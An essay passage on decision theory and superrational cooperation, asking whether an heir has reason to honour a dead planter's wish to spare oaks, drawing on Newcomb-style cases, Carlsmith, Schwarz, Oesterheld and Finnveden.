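Decision theorists usually discuss this problem with two other stories. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert without any cash. A driver offers to drive him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay once they are there, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so neither a causal nor an evidential reasoner would pay. Each can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. A functional reasoner would pay, and so gets the ride.

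The other story is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the player would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The player sees that both are full. Causal and evidential reasoners would both take the two boxes, since the million is there whatever they do. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000. They argue that this is exactly the same choice as paying the driver, because in both cases somebody grants a benefit worth a million only to a person she expects to give up a thousand afterwards. The forest case has the same structure with smaller stakes, a benefit of 5 and a later sacrifice of 1.

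Some philosophers still feel that the traveller should pay and that the player should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the difference may lie in the moral overtones of the desert story, where refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If they are right, we should also be wary of our intuitions about the planter, who was generous and asked for very little. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, proposes a version of the desert story that removes the gratitude. The driver is a mean, non-conscious AI system that demands that the traveller burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before he reaches the cash machine. Anyone who would still burn the money has a reason other than gratitude. This version is also closer to the case of the dead, because nobody is left to collect the payment when it is due.

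The traveller's case differs from the planter's in some respects. The traveller made a promise on the spot, and the driver could judge whether he meant it, whereas the planter had to predict the behaviour of someone who had promised her nothing and did not yet exist. Her accuracy would have been far below 99%, although with these payoffs anything over 56% would be enough, provided that her predictions varied with the heir.

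### Carlsmith's case for controlling the past

Carlsmith's argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In his version, someone copies a deterministic AI system on Monday. On Friday the system and its copy, far apart and receiving identical inputs, must each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Monday's program already determined what the system would do when it received Friday's inputs. The system is still free to choose on Friday, in the ordinary sense that its choice results from its own deliberation. If it sends the million, then it will always have been true that Monday's program would send the million when given those inputs.

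Carlsmith notes that this does not change Monday from one state to another. But in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either, and we still think people have a say in it. He suggests that we can have a say in the past in the same way, at least where something in the past depended on the answer our deliberation is now producing.

In the forest example, the idea is that there was already an answer in 1820 to what an heir who reasoned like the owner would do about the oaks. If the planter worked out that answer correctly and acted on it, the owner's decision settles what she worked out. This doesn't require influence to travel backwards in time, but the planter must have worked out the owner's answer rather than made a lucky guess about heirs in general.

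Carlsmith also imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box is full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both. He tries last-minute changes of mind and complicated reasoning, but the predictor is always right. After enough rounds he would feel that he could simply decide what the box contained, and he would take one box when playing for real money. He admits that this works best with a predictor of perhaps unrealistic precision, and that the intuition weakens as the prediction gets cruder. The planter's prediction was one of the cruder ones. If the owner decided the fate of the oaks by counting the letters in a sentence, nobody in 1820 could have foreseen the result. Carlsmith answers that the relevant correlation is the one that holds when the stakes are real, and an owner with money at stake doesn't usually decide by counting letters.

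One of Carlsmith's examples comes close to the case of the dead. A long-dead great-grandfather left the two Newcomb boxes in the attic of the family estate, filled according to what he expected his descendant to do. His predictions were right about 80% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is worth $800,000 on average, against $201,000 for taking both, so an evidential reasoner takes one. Yet this version strengthens Carlsmith's inclination to take both. He thinks this is partly because the attic remains there afterwards. Someone who has carried the opaque box downstairs and opened it can always go back up for the $1,000 in the other box, and by then he knows what the opaque box held. The owner of the forest is always in that position, because he can fell the oaks on any day of his life and already knows that the forest is there.

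Carlsmith nevertheless leans towards paying. In the desert, he would willingly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay in the city. If making himself pay is worth that, he asks, why not learn to keep commitments without the bomb? Doing so means breaking a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option will yield should choose the one that yields most. Carlsmith does not think this objection is decisive, but he sees another difficulty. An agent who follows the policy he would have wanted to commit himself to has to say from what standpoint he would have wanted it. His childhood self may have belonged to a religion he now rejects, and he may never have known everything the policy depends on without also knowing the one fact he has to ignore.

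This difficulty applies fully to the owner who grew up among the oaks. A common argument for updatelessness is that people would want to commit themselves while still ignorant. Oesterheld adds that committing can benefit them even after the event has happened, as long as they have not found out about it. But the owner was never ignorant in this way, so he has to act on a commitment he would have made in a position he was never in. If he also imagined not knowing which generation he belonged to, that might change how much weight he gave the planter's wishes as well as whether he honoured them.

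### The causal theorist's reply

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, sets out criticisms he first made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines someone who has committed a ruinous indiscretion and can buy a blackmailer's silence for $1, with no risk of ever facing such a demand again. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the victim is already facing blackmail and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The owner can answer the planter's advocates in the same way. He already has the forest, so the fact that people who would fell the oaks usually get no forest gives him no reason to spare the trees. Schwarz also discusses another case involving a past prediction. He grants that it would be good news if somebody had made the prediction, but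 denies that the agent has any control over whether they did.

Schwarz also disputes that functional reasoners do better. Among owners with an actual forest, those who fell the oaks get 5 and those who spare them get 4. The functional reasoner comes out ahead only if we also count the heirs who received nothing because the planter expected them to disobey. Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count them, much as an engineer might ask which kind of agent would do best over its lifetime. But the engineer would also have to consider what else the agent might meet, including someone who punished functional reasoners for being so. A simpler option is to build a causal reasoner who cares about others. An owner who values the planter's wish at more than 1 unit will spare the oaks without any unusual theory, and a planter who foresaw his concern would have planted for him. This may well be why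 people respect the wishes of the dead, but it gives the planter no bargaining claim on an owner who lacks that concern.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So if he follows the theory he has children, and leads a much worse life than a causal reasoner would. His father reasoned as he does but did not predict his choice, so a son who reasoned causally would still have been born and could stay happily childless. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov imagines a grandfather who does make a prediction, and has children only if his grandchildren would take one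 box in Newcomb's problem. A grandchild who would take both boxes is then unlikely to be born. Similarly, a planter who merely reasoned like some of her heirs would have left the forest to the others too. She could have withheld it from those who would ignore her only if she had predicted what her heirs would do.

Carlsmith suspects that much of this disagreement is about words. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays the driver, and that someone who can bind himself to pay should do so. They disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. But the owner still has to decide what to do with the hill. If he judges each act by its effects, the planter gets nothing from him as a trading partner. If he judges policies instead, she may get something, provided she planted because of what she expected people like him to do.

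### Whether a large universe restores the evidence

An evidential reasoner who has seen the forest might still find a reason to spare the oaks, because there is much he has not seen. Carlsmith imagines reading about prison camps of the First World War and hoping that the guards were as kind as the surviving evidence allows. The reader and the guards have similar genes and may make decisions in vaguely similar ways, so the reader's kindness today could be slight evidence that the guards were kind. Carlsmith wonders whether anyone who acted on this would be crazy. Still, the evidence is not screened off, because the reader does not know everything about how the guards behaved.

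A very large universe would contain far more agents whose choices nobody here has observed. Oesterheld supposes that a billion of them are correlated with us, and that our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. If we cooperated, we could then expect ten million more of them to cooperate. If the owner thinks of the oaks in this way, sparing them gives him 5 − 1 and felling them gives him 5, plus in each case whatever he expects from distant agents given that choice. Sparing is better if he expects over 1 unit more from them given that he spares the oaks, so each of the ten million would need to benefit him by only slightly more than a ten-millionth of a unit. They cannot send him money, so they can benefit him only by serving his world-directed preferences, and an owner who wanted only to be rich would still fell the oaks.

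An owner with wider concerns may again have an evidential reason to spare the oaks, but the 5 units the planter left him no longer count toward it, because he has them whether or not he spares the oaks. Everything he stands to gain by sparing the oaks comes from agents whose decisions he has not observed.

Some of those agents may be planters themselves. A large enough universe contains many other estates whose heirs reason as he does. His choice is evidence about what those heirs would do, and so about how many of their benefactors planted. If he cares how such families fare everywhere, he should compare 3.6 per family with 0.5 and spare the oaks, even though he has already seen his own forest. But this gain comes from the other planters, because his own planter acted once and he already knows what she did.

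He might still serve her wish, since this kind of cooperation does not require him to help the same person who helps him. But he could also use his 1 unit for somebody else. Sparing the oaks is worth 4 to the planter. If the same sacrifice would satisfy a wish worth 6 to a stranger who cooperates on the same terms, helping the stranger would do more for the cooperators' combined values. Her gift of the forest would put her ahead of the stranger only if the policy he shares with the other cooperators favours people who have already given.

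## How strongly decisions correlate across periods, and how strongly they must

An owner who spares the oaks because his choice is evidence of what other people choose needs to know how strong that evidence is. Correlation measures this as how much more likely another person is to cooperate given that the owner cooperates than given that the owner defects. It equals P(C|C) − P(C|D), where the letter before the bar is the other person's choice and the letter after it is the owner's. The correlation would be 1 for an exact copy of the owner and 0 for someone whose choice had nothing to do with his.

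Suppose two people each choose between keeping *c* for themselves and giving *b* to the other. Someone who cooperates can expect P(C|C) × *b*. Someone who defects keeps *c* and can also expect P(C|D) × *b*, because the other person may cooperate anyway. Cooperating is therefore better when

*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

Oesterheld gives the example of two people, each 80% likely to do whatever the other does. The correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must exceed five thirds of the cost. Between exact copies, any benefit above the cost is enough, while at a correlation of 0.01 the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost.

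Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If earlier people were 95% likely to provide for their successors whatever the owner does, their generosity gives him no reason of this kind to do anything.

The difference could also be negative, though Oesterheld thinks this is rare, since learning that one person cooperates normally makes us expect more cooperation from others. People often say that generations react against their parents, and if so, a dutiful owner should perhaps expect to have had spendthrift ancestors. But negative correlations can't hold between everybody. If each generation always did the opposite of its parents, it would always do the same as its grandparents.

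### Parties with unequal means

This threshold assumes that both people face the same choice. The planter and the owner faced different choices, since she could plant a whole forest and he can only leave part of it alone. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two unequal parties can both expect to gain from a deal.

Alice can give up 1 unit so that Bob gains *m*, and Bob can give up any amount *k* so that Alice gains *k* × *n*. Their leverage, *m* and *n*, is how much each can benefit the other per unit given up. Alice thinks that her keeping to the deal raises by *x* the probability that Bob keeps to it, and Bob thinks that his keeping to it raises by *y* the probability that Alice does. Finnveden calls *x* and *y* influence, although neither decision causes the other.

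Alice expects to gain if *x* × *k* × *n* is more than 1, so Bob's contribution *k* has to be more than 1/(*xn*). Bob expects to gain if *y* × *m* is more than *k*, so his contribution has to be less than *ym*. Some amount satisfies both of them only if *ym* is greater than 1/(*xn*), which is the same as saying that

*x* × *y* × *m* × *n* > 1.

A deal is possible, in other words, when the product of the two influences and the two leverages exceeds 1.

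In one of Finnveden's cases, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can only send her money dollar for dollar. Each thinks that keeping to the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. A deal is barely possible, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Alice expects to gain only if Bob sends more than $2, because she counts on only half of it, and Bob expects to gain only if he sends less than $2.50. If he sends $2.33, Alice expects 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, or about $0.17 each. Finnveden thinks this equal split might be the most natural choice. If they were exact copies, Bob could send anything between $1 and $5.

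In the forest example, the planter could give up 2 units to provide 5, and the owner can give up 1 to provide 4. Their leverages are 2.5 and 4, which multiply to 10, so their influences must multiply to more than 0.1. If the influences are equal, each must be above about 0.32. That is enough for some deal, but not necessarily for the one the planter proposed. She would need an influence above 0.5 to justify giving up 2 in the hope of 4, and the owner needs one above 0.2 to justify giving up 1 in the hope of 5. If both influences were 0.4, she would have had no reason to plant for the sake of this hill. She would have had a reason if she had asked for a hill 50% larger, and he would still have had a reason to agree.

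If either influence is zero, so is their product, and an owner who reasons evidentially has no influence over this planter once he has seen the forest. Her influence over him is also doubtful, because Finnveden's numbers represent what the parties believe, and a woman who planted trees in 1820 out of love for her family wasn't counting on her reasoning resembling a distant heir's.

### Large populations

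Weak correlations usually rule out a deal between two individuals. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice wants only paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 and a staple costs $1. Bob wants only staples and lives in a distant part of the universe where each item costs $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she forgoes, and Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he forgoes. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product of their influences and these exchange rates is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far too low for a deal.

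Now suppose that the universe contains a huge number of paperclip lovers in Alice's position and of staple lovers in Bob's. Everybody's influence over members of the other group is still 0.1, and their influence over members of their own group is 0.2. What Alice makes in her own world is now a negligible part of what she cares about. The main cost to her of keeping to the deal is that every other paperclip lover becomes 20 points more likely to make staples. The main benefit is that every staple lover becomes 10 points more likely to make paperclips. Since the cost also depends on influence, each side's influence over the other group has to be divided by its influence over its own:

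(0.1 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5.

This is above 1, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large, each staple lover could make between two and three paperclips for every one that a paperclip lover gives up.

If all these influences fell to a hundredth of their size, the result would still be 1.5, because Alice would expect to gain and lose a hundredth as much. The sizes of the groups also cancel out, since a deal can require more of each member of one group to make up for a difference in numbers. The result depends on the ratio of people's influence over those who want something else to their influence over those who want the same thing. Finnveden expects this ratio to be below 1 in most cases, because people tend to be more like those who share their values, and then leverage has to make up the difference.

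Suppose the many planters and heirs of a very large universe all care how such families fare everywhere. With leverages of 2.5 and 4, a deal is possible if the influence between planters and heirs is more than about a third of the influence within each group, however small both are. That is much easier to believe than an influence of 0.32 between two people born generations apart. But an owner who cares only about his own estate is still in the two-person case. Finnveden also assumes that everyone within a group is in exactly the same position and knows it. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive some variation, though he admits that variation would make fair deals harder to find.

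### Which acts count as the same choice

To say that the planter's choice correlates with the owner's, we have to say which of her acts corresponds to which of his, and planting a tree doesn't look much like leaving one alone. Finnveden defines "action" broadly enough to include deciding what to do by a certain procedure. People in different circumstances may then face the same choice, such as whether to be more inclined to help people with other values who plausibly reason as they do. More abstractly, each person could look for a joint policy that shares the gains fairly and that everyone expects to do better by following than by pursuing only their own aims. Each would then carry out their own part of it. The reasons for doing this don't depend on anyone's particular situation, so one person's decision to do it may be good evidence about another's.

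At a middling level of abstraction, the planter helped her successors. Plenty of people in every period have done that, so the owner would have many counterparts. But for him, the corresponding act would be to help his own successors. He might do that better by felling the oaks and endowing a school, because sparing the oaks serves a predecessor's wishes. A description that covers both planting and sparing the oaks would have to be something like "help people of other times when it matters more to them than to you".

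A broader description of a decision covers more people, but we learn less from it about each of them, since people do the same thing for different reasons. Oesterheld imagines that Anna wounds her right arm and bandages it with her left. When Bob later wounds his left arm, we expect him to bandage that one, because we know that Anna was trying to stop the bleeding. Anna would not conclude from this that people are generally likely to bandage things. If somebody acts only for a certain reason, their action is no evidence about people who do not know or care about that reason. Oesterheld therefore sees little point in cooperating on superrational grounds in a donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can.

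This suggests that the relevant description is "reason superrationally", which fits very few people of earlier periods. Oesterheld cites discussions of the argument from 1977 onwards. He can suppose that 99.99% of agents in the universe have no correlation with us in this respect, because so many others remain, but one planet's past contains far fewer people.

Some older ideas do come close. Kant's categorical imperative (1785) tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and Oesterheld notes that some philosophers read it as a rule of thumb based on this sort of reasoning. A planter who asked what would become of the estate if every generation felled trees and none planted them was thinking along similar lines. Finnveden leaves it open whether someone's rough but good-faith attempt at the procedure is evidence that others follow a much more advanced version,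 or the other way round. This matters a great deal for past cooperators, since few of them can have managed more than a rough attempt.

### Kindness and usable influence

Kind people in different periods may resemble each other closely without this giving anyone a reason to act. Suppose the owner is kind and would spare the oaks without ever thinking about correlation. His kindness may be some evidence that people like him were kind in 1820, but he would have spared the oaks without that evidence. Now suppose he meant to fell the oaks until he read about superrationality. His decision to spare them then comes from an argument that the kind people of 1820 never considered, so it is evidence about people whom the same argument would persuade, but not about people who were simply kind. His total influence includes every way in which his conduct resembles that of others, but he can use only the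 part that depends on reasoning about influence.

The distinction is not completely sharp, because an owner who starts to take the question "What if everyone did that?" seriously is reasoning partly as some of his ancestors did, so his choice is some evidence about theirs. But this restores only a small part of his total influence, and none of his influence over people who never asked themselves that question.

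Oesterheld makes a similar distinction about whom to help, arguing that cooperators can leave out anyone who does not cooperate superrationally at all. If one cooperator adopts this rule, others are more likely to adopt it too, but she loses nothing because it does not exclude her. He thinks any narrower rule carries the same risk as Dennis's exemption for himself, which is that others will reason the same way. Correlation comes in degrees, so the exclusion does too. In the two-person case, a cooperator gains more by helping someone whose decisions correlate more strongly with her own.

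This rule excludes kind people who acted from other motives. A grandmother who planted a thousand acres of trees out of love would get nothing from the bargain, while a neighbour who planted one tree because she thought similar people elsewhere would then do the same would get something. That would be a terrible way to decide whom to thank, but the grandmother would have planted her trees whatever her heirs were like, so a policy of honouring her wishes doesn't produce any extra trees.

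The case is different if the planter had never heard of superrationality and planted only because she predicted that her heirs would honour her request. Oesterheld calls an agent superrational if her decision correlates with ours, and by that definition the planter qualifies, however she understood her own decision.

Finnveden describes a game with three players, Ivan, Jane and Karl, that makes narrower exclusions look harder to avoid than Oesterheld suggests. Ivan can press a button that takes $1 from himself and $1 from Karl and gives Jane $3, and Jane can do the same for Ivan. If both press, each of them gains $2 and Karl loses $2. Karl has a button that takes $1 from himself and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, their combined gain is only $3, so Karl must lose money if Ivan and Jane are each to keep the $2 they could get without him. Ivan can reason that if he cooperates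 with Jane and ignores Karl, Jane will probably do the same, which is all he wants. Two living heirs who could both profit from timber that an ancestor wanted to preserve would be in much the same position as Ivan and Jane.

### Shared reasoning and shared values

DiGiovanni suspects that even people who reason superrationally correlate mainly with those who already want the same things. He is sceptical that ECL should guide humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. If each side's influence over people with different values were a tenth as strong as its influence over people with the same values, the product of the two sides' leverages would have to exceed 100. In a later note, DiGiovanni wrote that his scepticism "basically holds up", though he no longer considers the subject very important.

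Jim Buhler argued for a similar conclusion in 2023, in an essay he later published with a warning that it might not reflect his current views. On his account, two people's decisions correlate only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have come across compatible evidence. Because so much has to match, a match most likely comes from a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences. Similarly, two animals that look and behave alike are usually related, because evolution has rarely produced the same result twice. The genes and experiences that lead people to decide alike also shape what they value. A person's counterparts will therefore mostly share her values, or else have values she can hardly predict.

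Buhler, who is concerned with which causes altruists should work on, imagines a young woman who plans to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale and wonders whether to serve a compromise between her own aims and those of her counterparts instead. He agrees that in theory she should. But she can't find out what her counterparts want or in what proportions, so he thinks she would probably serve the compromise best by keeping to her plan. If she tries to help them on the basis of poor guesses, he thinks she is much more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain anything. He also thinks correlation is fragile. Her mood, or who presents an argument to her, could change how she responds to it, so even her own decisions on two different days might not correlate.

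Oesterheld had already considered the idea that we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves. He replied that decision theories are compatible with all kinds of values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but their values differ significantly. This is a good answer to the view that people with different values cannot accept the same theory, but it doesn't address Buhler's view that accepting the same theory is not enough.

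If Buhler is right about common origins, ancestors are in some ways better partners than aliens. The planter and the owner share genes, a family and a piece of land, so their decisions are more likely to correlate than those of two people in different galaxies. The owner also knows what the planter wanted, because the planter told her family.

Similar values don't prevent trade, either, if they concern different things. Two equally selfish people have the same kind of goal, but each wants the money for himself, and the donation game depends on this. Oesterheld describes a version with twenty pure sadists, whose prize is time to torture someone. Their values are as similar as people's can be, and they still gain by cooperating because each wants the time for himself. The planter might likewise be as devoted to the hill as the owner is to the business, and both might treat other people's projects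 in the same way. The sceptics' argument is stronger where both parties care about how the world as a whole goes, since people who think alike may then want the same world.

But Buhler's other conditions weigh against a correlation with ancestors. The planter had not come across the arguments the owner finds persuasive, and she grew up with different ideas about property, family and religion. A gap of two centuries seems very likely to break a correlation if two days can be enough.

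### Correlations that nobody can check

Oesterheld points out that correlation in this sense is about how confident one should be, not about recorded frequencies. If two similar people made the same decision every time, a statistician would find no correlation in the record, because neither decision ever varied. The owner's estimate depends on what the planter would have done if people like him had decided differently, so two people who agree on everything that has happened could still disagree about the estimate.

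Experience may not correct them, either. Suppose a planter suspects that her heirs would resent being asked to spare a hill, and would be more likely to fell the oaks if she asked, so she decides not to plant. In fact they would have been happy to comply, but she never asks, so she never finds out that she was wrong. Contemporaries who misjudge each other this way can discuss it or try cooperating now and then to see what happens, but neither is possible with people who are not yet born.

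In Finnveden's condition for large populations, this kind of disagreement is harmless if one group overestimates all its influence by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. But disagreement about relative influence does not cancel out, so if planters believed they had a lot of influence over other planters and almost none over heirs, the product could fall below 1 however confident the heirs were. The owner can work out his own estimates, but he also needs the planter's, and people in 1820 did not write down how closely they thought their decisions resembled those of their heirs.

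## Help that runs one way along a line of generations

The planter's beliefs don't matter if the owner expects to gain from somebody else. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation needs no reciprocity. If I act kindly, that is evidence that people in similar positions do too, and some of them may be able to help me even if I haven't helped them.

He illustrates this with a game called the donation circle. Six players are on a circular list, so each has a predecessor and a successor. Without communicating, each chooses C, which gives $5 to her successor, or D, which gives $2 to herself. Nobody can directly repay the player who helped her. A player who reasons like the others should still choose C, because if she does, her predecessor probably does too. Each player gets $5 if all six choose C, but only $2 if all six choose D.

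Ordinary self-interest can also sustain the circle if the game lasts many rounds. Each player copies what her predecessor did in the last round, so a defection travels round the circle and eventually harms the defector. But if one player fails to copy her predecessor, the others lose this reason to cooperate, and every extra player is another who might fail. The superrational reason to cooperate depends only on how strongly a player's choice correlates with her predecessor's, so adding players would not weaken it.

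### The donation ladder

The donation ladder has the same payoffs, but the players are in a straight line, so the first has no predecessor and the last has no successor. Repeating the game no longer helps a causal reasoner, because the effects of her choice can never reach her.

Oesterheld first supposes that the players don't know their positions. On a list of 100 players, each has a 99% chance of having a predecessor. If the players' choices always match, a player can expect $4.95 from cooperating and $2 from defecting, so she cooperates.

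If the players do know their positions, cooperation collapses. No. 1 has nobody who could have helped her, so she takes the $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1 will defect whatever he does, so he takes the $2 too. No. 3 works out what No. 2 will do, and so on down the list. No. 42 defects only because he has thought about what the forty-one players before him will decide. The same thing happens in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, where players are certain to defect in the last round and this undermines cooperation in all the earlier ones.

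Defection doesn't spread if the players are updateless, since even No. 1 then gives up her $2. Oesterheld also suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think about No. 1 at all. If No. 42 reasons that No. 41 is in nearly the same position as he is, No. 41 probably reasons that way too, and both cooperate. This remedy seems fragile, because a player who has already followed the argument about No. 1 can hardly forget it.

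In another version, the donation tree, a player who cooperates gives $2 each to at least three players further down the list, and a player who defects keeps $5. Each beneficiary gains less than the cooperator gives up, but together they gain at least $6. When each player has exactly three beneficiaries, cooperation is worthwhile only if the players' choices correlate at more than about 0.83, compared with 0.4 on a long ladder.

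### Stronger and weaker parties

Such a line can also rank parties by their power over one another. In Oesterheld's Intergalactic relations case, many civilisations have evolved in similar ways but at different times, so some are far more advanced than others. Most hide, and none knows where it ranks. You lead one of these civilisations and discover a much weaker one. Your advisers want you to destroy it and use its resources. The weaker civilisation could never punish you for destroying it or reward you for sparing it. But if your decision correlates strongly enough with those of other civilisations, sparing it is evidence that a stronger one would spare you.

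This reason depends on civilisations not knowing which of them is strongest. If every civilisation advertised its strength, the strongest would learn that it had nobody to fear. Like No. 1 on the ladder, it would then have no reason to spare anyone unless it was updateless.

The living have a similar power over the dead. The owner can do what he likes with the planter's hill, and whoever comes after him can do the same with anything he leaves behind. He knows the planter is powerless, but he still has a reason to treat her well if he expects others to have the same power over him.

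In another of Oesterheld's examples, the beneficiaries could never have helped their benefactor. Luca cares only about conscious experience, and he believes that computation alone cannot produce it. He also believes that some universes consist entirely of computation and that their inhabitants reason as we do but feel nothing. He doesn't care what happens in those universes, so their inhabitants cannot help him there, but he can easily serve their values in his own world. Oesterheld thinks he should, because other agents, including some he cannot help, are then more likely to serve his values.

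Luca's beneficiaries must still be cooperators of some kind, since Oesterheld leaves out anyone who does not cooperate superrationally at all. The dead could meet this condition through what they did while alive. They need not have cooperated with everyone who now cooperates with them. Oesterheld imagines people in a simple universe who have little reason to believe in other universes, and so cooperate only among themselves. He thinks people elsewhere should help them anyway.

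### Two ladders through time

Help between generations runs in both directions, and each kind forms its own one-way chain. Earlier people give later ones material help, such as forests, money and knowledge. Later people help earlier ones by honouring their wishes after they die.

On the material ladder, a generation leaves something to its successors and hopes that its predecessors did the same. But it can usually see what they left. A forest owner who has walked through his forest already knows whether his predecessor planted trees, so planting trees for his successor would give him no further evidence about it. Oesterheld finds a similar ladder within a single life. Someone who cared only about her present experiences might still be kind to her later selves, because this would be evidence that her earlier selves had been kind to her. But she too will often already know whether they were.

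On the honouring ladder, each generation serves its predecessors' wishes and hopes that its successors will serve its own. The owner's successors have not acted yet, so he has seen nothing that would stop his choice from being evidence about theirs. If he is an evidential reasoner, this gives him a new reason to spare the oaks.

His successors may also be more like him in the relevant way than the planter was, since they will be able to read the same arguments about correlated decisions. But they may have read something that convinces them those arguments are wrong.

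Suppose now that honouring the planter's wish would cost the owner 2 units, and that having his own wishes honoured would be worth 5 to him. He can gain only if he has a successor, and only to the extent that honouring her wish makes that successor more likely to honour his. Honouring therefore pays when

5 × (chance of a successor) × (correlation) > 2.

If the chance of a successor is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.5, the left side is 2.25, and he should honour her wish. If the correlation is only 0.4, the left side is 1.8, and he should not. The 5 units must also come from a world-directed preference, since he will be dead when his successors act.

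Many wishes need the cooperation of more than one successor. An orchard survives, for example, only if every later owner leaves it alone. Suppose the current owner is certain to have successors, and each has a 90% chance of honouring his wish if he honours the planter's and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Suppose also that, given his choice, they decide independently. Honouring the planter's wish then raises the chance that the orchard lasts three generations from about 6% to 73%. This gain of 67 percentage points is larger than the 50 he would get if he needed only one successor to comply. Over longer periods the gain shrinks, to 43 points for eight generations and 39 for nine. Giving up 2 for a chance of 5 is justified only if the gain is more than 40 points, so it is justified for eight generations but not for nine. The argument therefore works better for an owner who wants something to last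 a century or two than for one who wants it to last for ever.

The planter benefits from all this without having contributed to it. The owner's reward comes from his successors, so his calculation would be the same if she had left him nothing but her request. He would have a similar reason to keep a footpath open for a dead farmhand who never owned any trees.

Her gift would matter if people shared a narrower policy, such as honouring only those who left them something. The owner could safely adopt this policy as long as he meant to leave something himself. It would also be less of a burden than honouring everyone. *What We Owe the Past* cites Toby Ord's estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived, of whom only 7% are alive now. The living could not serve the wishes of all the dead.

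### A known last generation

Anderson (2013), in *Intergenerational Bargains*, proposes treating relations between generations as bargains in which past, present and future people have a similar standing. On the honouring ladder, though, a generation's place in the line matters a great deal. Suppose each of ten generations honours the one before. The first has nobody to honour, so it gains 5 and gives up nothing. Each of the next eight gives up 2 and gains 5. The tenth loses 2 and gains nothing. The average gain per generation is 2.7.

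If the tenth generation knows it is the last, it has no selfish reason to contribute. The ninth can foresee this, so it has no selfish reason to contribute either, and the same reasoning applies to every generation back to the second. This is the donation ladder with known positions, except that the last generation plays the role of No. 1 and defection spreads backwards through time.

Cooperation can survive if nobody knows when the line will end. If each generation has a 90% chance of being followed by another, there will still be ten generations on average, but none of them can be sure that it is the last. However, the incentive weakens as the chance of a successor falls. At a correlation of 0.5, honouring stops being worthwhile once that chance drops to 80%, and even with perfect correlation, it stops being worthwhile at 40%.

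Austin Chen raises a similar case in *What We Owe the Past*. He asks whose happiness a utilitarian should try to increase if humanity will die out in ten years. He finds making people as happy as possible for those ten years somewhat unsatisfactory, since they will soon be as dead as the people of 1800 are now. He suggests also looking for easy ways to honour the dead, such as visiting their graves, upholding their wills and supporting their children. This may persuade someone who cares about the dead, but the last people could not hope that anyone on Earth would do the same for them. They would therefore have a bargaining reason only if they were updateless or hoped to gain from cooperators elsewhere in the universe.

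### Setting an example

Honouring the dead so that others will honour us may not require correlated decisions, because successors can watch how we treat the dead and learn how to treat us. One reader of *What We Owe the Past* wanted to spend time with ageing relatives partly to show future descendants how to care for an old person, and said this was not for decision-theoretic reasons. Another reader thought a culture that respects its ancestors might have more children, because parents could expect those children to carry their values forward.

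There is also a causal explanation of why people began to honour the dead. *A Proximate Mechanism for Communities of Agents to Commemorate Long Dead Ancestors* describes a computer simulation in which agents formed relationships, told one another about them, and died. The agents spontaneously developed a simple form of ancestor commemoration. The paper suggests that such customs may reduce social distance within a group and so encourage reciprocity. If so, the custom could spread because it helps the living cooperate with each other, whether or not anyone hopes to be honoured after death.

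We can separate the effect of example from the effect of correlation by asking what happens when nobody is watching. Oesterheld points out that someone who cooperates only to influence how others react has no reason to help people who will never know about it. If she can save money by convincingly pretending to help, she should. An owner who wanted only to set an example could put up a plaque in the planter's memory and fell the oaks on the far side of the hill. But if he is relying on correlation, this pretence gains him nothing, because people who reason as he does will also put up a plaque to him and ignore his wishes.

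Suppose his successors have a 90% chance of honouring his wishes if he spares the oaks openly. If nobody ever finds out what he did, the chance is 60% if he spared them and 40% if he felled them. Of the 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures, 30 come from his example and 20 from correlation. With a 90% chance of having a successor, sparing the oaks openly is worth 2.25 to him, which is more than the 2 he loses by not felling them. Sparing them secretly is worth only 0.9. If he attributed all 50 points to correlation, he would wrongly conclude that he should spare the oaks even when nobody could ever know.

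We could estimate the effect of example by comparing heirs who knew how their parents had treated a will with heirs who did not. Correlation is much harder to measure, because even if people who secretly honoured the dead tended to have respectful successors, a shared family temperament might explain it. Oesterheld thinks no experiment could settle whether superrationality works, because the theories differ only on what would have followed from decisions that nobody made. If the owner spares the oaks in secret and his successors honour his wishes, a causal theorist can always say they would have done so anyway.

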